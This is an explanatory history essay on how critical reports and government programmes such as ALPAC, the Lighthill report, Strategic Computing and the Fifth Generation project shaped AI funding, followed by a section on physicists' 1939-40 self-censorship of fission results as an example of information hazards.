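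Two critical reports contributed to the cuts in AI funding. In 1966, American scientists judged that machine translation had no practical prospects, and in 1973 a British mathematician dismissed much of the rest of AI. But American agencies had been reducing translation research for years before 1966, and the council that commissioned the British report had steered its author beforehand. The usual account therefore overstates the reports' role when it says they ended the funding and brought on the first AI winter, a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply.

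Researchers had promised a great deal. On 7 January 1954, a team from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating a small set of carefully chosen Russian sentences. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM).

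### What ALPAC measured

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had all funded machine translation. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it. Two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The committee decided that the agencies were paying for a practical tool, so it asked whether the tool was needed and whether it saved money.

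ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's total spending on translation at about $13 million a year, so even a machine that did all of this work at no cost could not have saved more than that. There was also no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

At an Air Force centre in Ohio, a computer produced rough translations from Russian and people corrected them. This cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the centre's own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English translations tend to be longer than the Russian originals, but even if 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, the service would have charged only about $21. The machine-aided translations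 also took 109 days on average, while the service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

The quality of machine translation was poor. In one sample that ALPAC printed, the computer had rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a 1965 test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After human correction, the gaps shrank to 11% and 13%.

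The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It wanted the government to spend on making human translation faster and cheaper, partly with computer-made glossaries, and to support the study of language by computer as a science. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that science.

Some of the committee's comparisons were unfair. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that the committee compared the output of general systems, two of them still experimental, with that of the 1954 demonstration, whose designers had built it for a few sentences. The committee also considered only the needs of American officials and scientists reading Russian. Its often-quoted figure of $20 million for ten years of research included computer equipment and work in linguistics, and Hutchins thinks American machine translation research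 received closer to $12 million or $13 million.

Some users were also happier than the committee expected. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read uncorrected machine translations, which cost no less than human ones but arrived much sooner. This shows that speed could matter more to a reader than good English, though the economic case for machine translation remained weak for most government work.

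### What happened to the translation money

The report came out in November 1966. By then, several of the main American projects had already closed or lost their government funding, according to Hutchins and another history, *Machine Translation in North America*.

| Project | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Universities of Michigan and Washington | 1962 |
| Georgetown University | Government money stopped after 1963 |
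| Harvard University and the University of California, Berkeley | 1964 |
| IBM, Yorktown Heights | 1966 |
| Bunker-Ramo, a computer company | 1967 |
| Wayne State University | 1972 |
| University of Texas | 1975, revived in 1978 with money from Siemens |

Three of these projects had ended or lost their funding before the committee first met. Bryce Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic, and spending less, for four or five years. The research had given them reason to be pessimistic. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations and found that the output needed human editing, which made the process slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. The project's director still told Nelson in 1967 that "freely usable" machine translation was four or five years away.

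ALPAC's judgment therefore contributed to the cuts. The decline began without it, but the committee gave the agencies a reason not to resume funding when computers improved. Hutchins writes that substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years. Research continued in Europe and Japan, where people had more need to translate between several languages. *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) describes American government support as virtually eliminated, but calls the reduction timely because researchers had largely exhausted the available methods.

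The Air Force kept using machine translation. In 1970 it installed Systran, designed by Peter Toma, whose company had supplied one of ALPAC's discouraging samples.

### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council paid for much of the country's university research. In the early 1970s AI groups were asking it for more money, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, commissioned a survey of the field from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the survey and delivered it in 1972. The council published it with comments by four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

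Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in particular tasks such as reading print or assembling products.
- C, computer studies of the central nervous system, which aimed to explain how brains and minds work.
- B, a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. It covered machines that combined a camera with a mechanical hand, but also chess programs, conversation about toy blocks, and general problem-solving.

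Lighthill found respectable if disappointing results in advanced automation and in computer-based research on the central nervous system, but very little in the robotics work meant to bridge them. He argued that without a successful bridge, AI was not really one field. He expected the automation work to merge into engineering, and the nervous system research into psychology and biology, over the next 25 years.

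Lighthill also mentioned letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took such claims as a reason to check how earlier predictions had turned out. However, he gave the council no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report left out his comments on particular British groups.

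### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that AI researchers had not faced up to the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying sequences of r steps, with n choices at each step, has nʳ sequences to try. The table assumes a computer that tries a million sequences a second.

| Steps | Time with 10 choices per step | Time with 2 choices per step |
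|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | Almost none |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 3 million years | 1 second |

Faster computers help very little. With ten choices per step, a machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead in the same time.

The last column shows why researchers relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising choices. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but only when programmers built in human knowledge of one narrow subject. For example, the best chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, which he attributed to the human knowledge built into them.

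The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that category B was for studying heuristics. He thought B should stand for basic research. He considered Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far better heuristics might go.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, made a similar objection in a 1974 review. He argued that the three categories left out the field's main aim, which was to study how any solver, human or machine, can represent information and use it to solve problems. In a passage quoted by Agar (2020) in *What is science for?*, he wrote that if one took the categories seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". McCarthy admitted that AI had been "only moderately successful" and that some colleagues had published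 mistaken predictions. But he blamed those on particular general-purpose schemes that had failed, and expected that somebody would eventually find one that worked.

Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but never asked for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He also rejected the label "building robots", writing that robots were test equipment, like the wind tunnels engineers use to study flight. He argued that the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds is the science of aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel, and that AI was trying to develop the equivalent science of intelligence.

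Michie listed some general methods that researchers had already found, including alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip any line of play that cannot change its choice of move. In the best case, it cuts the number of final positions to examine from nʳ to about 2 × nʳᐟ², so the 20-step search in the table would take less than six hours instead of 3 million years. The method works in any two-player game of this kind. But the best case requires the program to examine the strongest moves first, and in 1973 programmers had to supply the knowledge for that. The example therefore partly supports both men.

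Lighthill had shown that blind search would not produce general intelligence, a point his critics already accepted, but he had not shown that people would always have to supply the knowledge that guides the search.

### What the council wanted to hear

Agar studied Lighthill's papers and found that the Science Research Council had given a "preliminary steer" to a report it presented as independent. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, adds that the council was worried about cost, because Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

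Lighthill was also a predictable choice. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. In 1966, he and another champion of applied science wrote a minority report for a panel reviewing the Culham fusion laboratory.

Haigh's claim may be too strong. In 1972 a panel of the council's computing committee recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, and the council published responses from Lighthill's critics alongside his report. The council seems to have been leaning towards a cut without having formally decided on one.

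The comments gave the council little reason to change its mind. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, basically agreed with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins valued AI mainly as a way to understand human thought. Even Sutherland, who defended basic AI, wrote that much of the British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories and that there was no point in spending £1 million on it immediately. He wanted to train young researchers first.

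What happened next varied between institutions:

- **Edinburgh.** Michie's department was already quarrelling over administration and access to computers before Lighthill reported. Afterwards the university reorganised it, and other AI work continued while Michie, as Lighthill put it in 1982, "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill thought that AI at Edinburgh had flourished as a result. That same year, however, Needham and a colleague called for a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities".
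- **Sussex.** Longuet-Higgins moved there in 1974. The Royal Society paid for his professorship until 1988, so his own post did not depend on the council.
- **Bristol.** The psychologist Richard Gregory had left Edinburgh in 1970 with money from the Medical Research Council to set up a laboratory for the study of the brain and perception.

Researchers in Lighthill's category C (computer-based study of the central nervous system) could turn to other funders, but those in category B (robot building) depended heavily on the Science Research Council. Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI "dried up quickly" after the report, but gives no figures, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Large-scale support returned only in the 1980s, under the Alvey programme.

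The council mostly used Lighthill's judgment to justify a choice about Michie's laboratory that it was already inclined to make, but the judgment helped cause the cuts to the rest of British AI. The council's worry about computers might on its own have led it to refuse one or two large grants. Lighthill's argument that AI was not a proper field gave it a reason to doubt every application for basic research.

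### American cuts without a critical report

Popular accounts often say Lighthill also influenced AI funding in the United States. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. It gave most of the money to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any promise of specific results.

Congress ended that arrangement for reasons unrelated to AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research. Late in 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct relationship to a military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but Haigh describes a similar law aimed at ARPA in 1973. The agency also added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.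 The new rules covered physics and mathematics as well as AI. The first of them passed before Lighthill began his survey, and his report had no visible effect on American funding.

DARPA's speech programme is a useful test because it began with a precise forecast. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a group of scientists proposed in 1971 a five-year effort to build a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers. The system would have a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and would misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, far more than ordinary laboratory computers could execute in a second.

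In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets. DARPA nevertheless ended the programme and did not fund speech research on that scale again until 1984. Harpy stored every sentence its grammar allowed in a single network and found the path that best matched the sound. This met the targets efficiently, but it would not work for a pilot or an officer who spoke freely. The scientists had correctly judged what they could build in five years, but the military did not want to use the result.

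The third American case concerns neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed an early neural network, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits. Many people credit the book with ending funding for neural networks.

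The simplest limit is that no choice of weights makes a unit with two inputs switch on when exactly one input is active and stay off otherwise. Suppose the inputs have weights w₁ and w₂, and the unit switches on when the total weight of its active inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when neither input is active, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are active.

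Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train such a network. Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers would not help much, but they had not proved it.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, argued in 1996 that the book had less effect than people later believed. Researchers had known about the limits for years, and several leading groups had moved on to other work by the mid-1960s. He wrote that supporters of the rival approach, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, came to treat the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, although Minsky and Papert had not proved this. Their judgment was at most a contributing cause of the cuts, and as with ALPAC, it probably served mainly to discourage people from returning to a field that many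 had already left.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, doubled between 1969 and 1973 to 1,241. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years, it had reached 3,500. SIGART's parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Ten people pioneered the field at a summer workshop in 1956, and nearly 1,000 registered for its international conference in 1977.

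These figures rule out a general loss of interest, but they don't measure funding. A student could join SIGART for a small fee even if a laboratory at the same university was losing its grant. Haigh accepts that the few well-known laboratories that relied on DARPA may have suffered, and suggests that their members shaped the story of a winter because they gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

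Funding fell for machine translation, for British basic research and probably for some of DARPA's favoured laboratories. But the cuts came in different years and for different reasons, and the field as a whole kept growing, so this was not an AI winter in the sense of a sharp fall in both funding and interest.

### Right about the methods of the day

ALPAC was right about the translation programs of 1966, which relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, wrote in a 1964 paper that researchers had reached a "semantic barrier" because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it well. He still told Pierce he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, and the committee printed both statements. Pierce wrote his separate appeal for computational linguistics after another Academy committee reviewed the report, because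 of a fear that the report alone might end support for that research too.

The public took away the simpler message that machine translation was hopeless. Systems that learned from large collections of existing translations eventually disproved this, but they needed computers and quantities of digital text that did not exist in 1966. More money for the old projects would probably not have produced such systems much sooner.

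Lighthill's forecasts were fairly accurate for the 25 years he tried to cover. He reported a general view that programs able to learn across a wide range of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and none appeared in that time. IBM's Deep Blue would have surprised him by beating the world chess champion in 1997, but it used the method he had described, very fast search guided by knowledge that people had put in. He was wrong about machines reading handwriting, which he called "completely out of reach", because American post offices were using machines to do it by the late 1990s.

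The failures Lighthill listed were those of particular programs on slow computers, so they did not justify his larger conclusion that there was no worthwhile science of intelligence between engineering and biology. Today's language models translate, write programs and prove theorems using general learning methods, without programmers having to supply the rules for each subject. Lighthill had refused to speculate about anything after 2000 and advised the council not to base its decisions on such speculation.

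## Why did governments fund AI again in the 1980s, and why did they stop?

In October 1981, eight years after the Lighthill report, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large computing programmes. The official who persuaded Congress to fund the American programme thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach, but he still warned legislators about Japan. By 1989 his former agency had cut its spending on AI and robotics by about a third, after a new director of its computing office decided that the field lacked the ideas it needed.

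### What Japan set out to build

The ministry called its project the Fifth Generation. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, simple integrated circuits and then chips that each held a whole processor. Fifth-generation machines were meant to store knowledge, draw conclusions from it and communicate with people in ordinary language.

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, describes the technical approach as a combination of logic programming and parallel processing. In logic programming, people give the computer facts and rules, and it works out what follows. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can name Yumi's grandmother without being told how to find her. Each such step is an inference, and reasoning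 about a large subject takes a great many. The Japanese hoped to make inference fast enough through parallel processing, in which many processors work on different parts of a problem at once.

The project therefore depended on two guesses: that logic was a good way to represent what people know, and that machines built specially for it would keep outperforming ordinary computers, which were improving every year.

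### Did American officials believe the forecast?

DARPA commissioned *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American effort, and then stopped paying for the book. The book shows that Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979, wanted a bigger budget before Japan had announced anything. He believed that microchips, computer design and AI were all ready for major advances. In September 1982 he proposed spending about $650 million to $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

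DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading the wrong way, but he still used them to win support for the programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he admitted later, adding that he had made the trip to gather material for that argument.

Other people were sincerely worried. Japanese companies had already taken much of the market for cars and memory chips, so it was easy to imagine them doing the same with AI. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, told a congressional committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA as one way to respond. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Battista urged DARPA to spend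 substantially more than the $50 million Cooper was requesting to start the programme.

The United States overestimated the Japanese threat, as it had the missile gap, and both overestimates helped to raise American spending. This time, however, the official asking for the money did not believe the overestimate. President Reagan signed the first appropriation in December 1983.

The Japanese forecast contributed to that decision. Roland and Shiman think the argument about Japan did more than any other to persuade Congress, while Kahn and Cooper used it to justify a programme they already wanted. Reagan's military build-up also helped. Roland and Shiman write that he practically doubled defence spending in his first year, but *Computer technology*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the increase from 1981 to 1982 at 18%.

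Two prominent engineers, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, and Everett had helped develop America's computerised air defences. Both served on a Defense Department panel that reviewed the programme's military uses, and Brooks warned of "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. The panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, and the two engineers' doubts had no visible effect.

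### Britain and Europe respond

In Britain, a committee under John Alvey, the head of research at British Telecom, answered the Japanese plan with a report in 1982. According to The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, quarrels between government departments, and between universities and industry, had until then kept Britain from matching American and Japanese efforts. The report ended the deadlock. In April 1983 ministers accepted its figure of about £350 million over five years, as Hansard (1983) records. The committee had also recommended paying 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers set the government's share of all industrial work at half because they feared that companies with too little of their own money at stake would lose interest in the results.

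Alvey's report contributed to the decision by giving ministers a costed plan that rival departments could accept. It is weaker evidence that ministers believed in thinking machines, because only one of the programme's four fields, knowledge-based systems, was clearly AI. The others were microchips, software engineering and how people interact with computers. The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, which began in 1984, was broader and included office equipment and factory automation.

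| Programme | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government |
| ESPRIT, European Community (first phase) | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion ecus, the Community's currency unit, half of it public money |

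The Japanese project cost less than half as much as the American programme it had helped to justify. It was also fairly open. According to Hansard, its managers toured Britain in October 1985 in return for a visit by people from the Alvey programme.

Most of the American money went to work other than AI. In 1986 AI research received about $20 million of the roughly $104 million available to Strategic Computing. Much of the rest paid for faster computers and military applications.

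### What Strategic Computing promised

Kahn wanted to pay for research and let the uses emerge. He thought asking for a list of results in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find. Cooper was sure Congress would not pay on those terms. The plan they published in October 1983 therefore promised one application for each armed service, with a timetable running to 1993.

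| Application | Promise in 1983 | Progress by the end of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Averaged 14 km/h on a test road and steered around rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Help a pilot in real time with everything from navigation to tactics | Two teams preparing for their first major demonstration, and pilots testing a 200-word speech recogniser in F-16s |
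| Battle management (Navy) | Work out the enemy's deployment, propose and simulate strikes, and write the operations plan | One of five planned programs for the Pacific Fleet in routine use, tracking which ships were ready |

The vehicle received the most publicity. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, asked experts in computer vision how quickly they could make progress. He found their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that the researchers still thought was too hard and Kelly thought was too easy.

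In May 1985 the vehicle drove itself along a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, slower than walking pace. The engineers then discovered that shadows, dirt on the road and low sunlight glinting off pebbles confused its vision system. A program that assumed flat ground failed on hills, and one written for hills failed on curves. But in the summer of 1987 the vehicle became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country by a route it had chosen itself.

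Cooper had expected deadlines like these to speed up the research, but DARPA had started the applications at the same time as the research they depended on. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to pass a public demonstration every few months and could not risk an embarrassing failure, so it relied mainly on technology it could already buy. That November, the day after the vehicle passed its hardest road test, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project, and DARPA then dropped the remaining targets. It cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army, which had no plans for robotic vehicles, had shown little interest.

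Battle management did better because the Navy wanted it. Officers at Pearl Harbor set the requirements and tested each version on live data, and by 1987 the program could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. It was useful but fell far short of the automated strategist in the plan.

### Schwartz and the cuts

Strategic Computing's first budget cuts had nothing to do with AI. In December 1985 Congress and the president agreed on automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. By July 1986 the budget for the part of the programme run by DARPA's computing office had fallen from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. AI was relatively well protected. Its funding within Strategic Computing fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered to $22.9 million in 1987, while the budget for new computer designs fell by almost half.

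Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, became director of the office in November 1987. He thought AI was possible in principle but premature, because computers were too slow and programs that handled small problems could not cope with large ones. He said that however hard an agency drove its rowers, "you are not going to row to the moon", and he believed more money would not help until somebody had better ideas.

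Schwartz also objected to the way DARPA chose its goals. He compared the agency to a swimmer struggling against the current towards a chosen destination. He wanted it to wait for a wave, like a surfer, and put its limited money into fields that were already advancing.

DARPA's computing office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987 and less than $31 million in 1989. Strategic Computing's total budget rose from $102 million to $132 million in 1988, its highest level, so a shortage of money does not explain the cut. Schwartz's judgment was decisive. His predecessor, Saul Amarel, was an AI researcher who had defended the field through a much worse budget crisis. Lighthill had also complained that AI methods failed on larger problems, but he could only advise a council, whereas Schwartz controlled the budget. DARPA was also the main federal funder of AI, according to the National Research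 Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), so researchers who lost its support had few other sources of funding.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University thought Schwartz had already made up his mind. They showed him three years of measured progress in speech recognition, navigation and language, and he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas". Yet he increased the budget for speech research, which was developing standard tests, and for the university's self-driving vehicle.

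The programme's results mostly support his diagnosis. DARPA had paid two companies to develop general-purpose tools for building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of rules. The tools never became usable in the military applications. Amarel himself had come to doubt that one method of solving problems could serve many different tasks. The same difficulty had appeared on the test road, where each new kind of terrain seemed to need its own program.

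### The market for AI computers

The market for specialised AI computers collapsed at about the same time, mainly because cheaper general-purpose computers had become fast enough to run the same software. Companies had been buying machines designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse to 1987 and lists it separately from DARPA's cuts of 1988, although people often treat the two as one event. Schwartz arrived too late in 1987 to have caused the collapse.

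Together, the two setbacks left AI with fewer customers and less public money. This combination fits the usual meaning of an AI winter better than the events of the 1970s do.

Britain also reduced its spending from 1988, but this is poor evidence of disappointment with AI, because the government had planned from the start for the Alvey programme to last five years. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) already gave June 1988 as the programme's closing date.

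### How the Fifth Generation ended

The Japanese project ran for its full ten years and presented its results in 1992. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for achieving large gains in speed with parallel processing. He wrote that the project would be "a total failure" if judged by its economic effect so far, which was probably close to zero. But he thought this was the wrong test for basic research and expected the long-term effect to be enormous.

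Bibel specialised in automated reasoning, so he was likely to be sympathetic. His defence would have surprised the foreign officials who had funded their own programmes because they feared losing a market to Japan. The guess about parallel processing was right, since today's AI systems run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. But logic programming remained a specialist technique, and the systems that eventually made money learn from data instead.

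### What survived

Japan kept the engineers it had trained, who numbered in the hundreds or perhaps thousands, according to Watkins, citing a New York Times report of June 1992. The government was already starting a successor program called Real World Computing. In the United States, DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science.

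The American work on parallel computers survived best. It grew into a separate programme for high-performance computing, which took over much of Strategic Computing's money and dropped the goal of machine intelligence. Speech recognition also continued. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 95% accuracy, though it took ten seconds to process each second of speech.

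Carnegie Mellon's vehicle outlasted the Martin Marietta vehicle it was meant to assist. Its builders could test risky ideas at low speed and without an audience, while Martin Marietta was preparing for demonstrations. In the early 1990s the Army helped to pay for a new series of autonomous vehicles, and the university used money from that effort to build a successor that reached 100 km/h on the highway. The successor steered with a neural network, a method that Strategic Computing had discounted.

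## What happened when scientists kept quiet about what was feasible?

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing results that might help Germany judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. They failed that year but largely succeeded in the United States in 1940. German physicists later rejected a reactor material that the Americans secretly knew would work. Soviet readers, however, noticed that the papers had stopped and guessed why.

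An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. In a 2011 paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such hazards into classes, three of which matter here:

- **Data hazard.** The danger lies in specific details, such as a measurement or a blueprint.
- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work those out.
- **Attention hazard.** Drawing attention to something raises the risk, even if it is already public.

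### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

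Fission offered a better mechanism for a chain reaction, if each splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but they disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen.

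On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning him that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and saying that a cable about withholding results might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

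Szilard's friends now tried to win over everyone else at once. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but editors would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret, but he agreed to help.

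Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group feared that others would publish first and make it harder for them to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan for secrecy came from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. They had also read, probably in an American press release of 16 March, that the rival group in Washington had announced the same discovery in February. The release was wrong, because the Washington group had found a different, harmless kind of neutron.

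The French also relied on a feasibility judgment. They thought a bomb would need tons of ordinary uranium and was many years away, if it was possible at all, but that a power reactor was much closer. They were right about ordinary uranium, but nobody had yet thought seriously about separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. By then the Columbia physicists had also stopped withholding their results and asked for their papers to be published.

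### How quickly governments reacted

The French estimate prompted Paul Harteck to write to the German army and the physicist Georg Joos to write to the education ministry. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, a week after the paper appeared. In Britain, George Thomson, who later chaired the MAUD Committee, warned his government.

Weart seems to overstate the case when he writes that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and that its failure was disastrous. By Ord's account, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week in early 1939, so German physicists would hardly have missed it for long. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that the German education ministry's project also stalled within months, because the ministry had little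 power and the army drafted many of the physicists. When George Pegram of Columbia approached the US Navy in March, it only asked him to keep it informed.

The French papers helped start official research in Germany and Britain, but only in the form of studies. If the French had not published, both countries might have begun some months later. The delay in Britain could have mattered more, because British work later persuaded the Americans.

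### How American journals closed

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany withheld their work on fission, but American physicists kept publishing theirs. Szilard asked Lyman Briggs's uranium committee to intervene, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back a paper. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral replied that the scientists could censor themselves.

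Szilard had already held back his own calculations for a reactor when, in late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would produce the element later called plutonium. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, and he agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The two physicists had not seen the connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

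The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had begun asking journal editors to send him doubtful papers. According to Smyth, Breit circulated each paper to a small committee and then told the editor whether to print it. He told editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Ernest Lawrence wrote that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but France was falling and he felt the United States was practically at war. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission, although it had no legal power. The *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

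### The graphite case

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as heavy water that slows neutrons but absorbs few of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to obtain than heavy water, but physicists had to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Impurities such as boron can ruin that measurement, because one boron atom absorbs about as many slow neutrons as 200,000 carbon atoms.

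1. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a graphite reactor could work.
2. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep quiet.
3. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported on their own measurements, which suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Impurities in their sample probably misled them.
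4. The Germans had no American figure to make them doubt this result. They relied on heavy water, mostly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged, and never got enough.

Weart thinks that publishing the American figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord calls graphite a surprisingly important stumbling block and writes that the Germans never discovered their mistake. Mark Walker, however, writes that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected impurities in the graphite in 1941 and explained how to avoid them, and that Army Ordnance stayed with heavy water because it judged that purifying enough graphite would cost too much.

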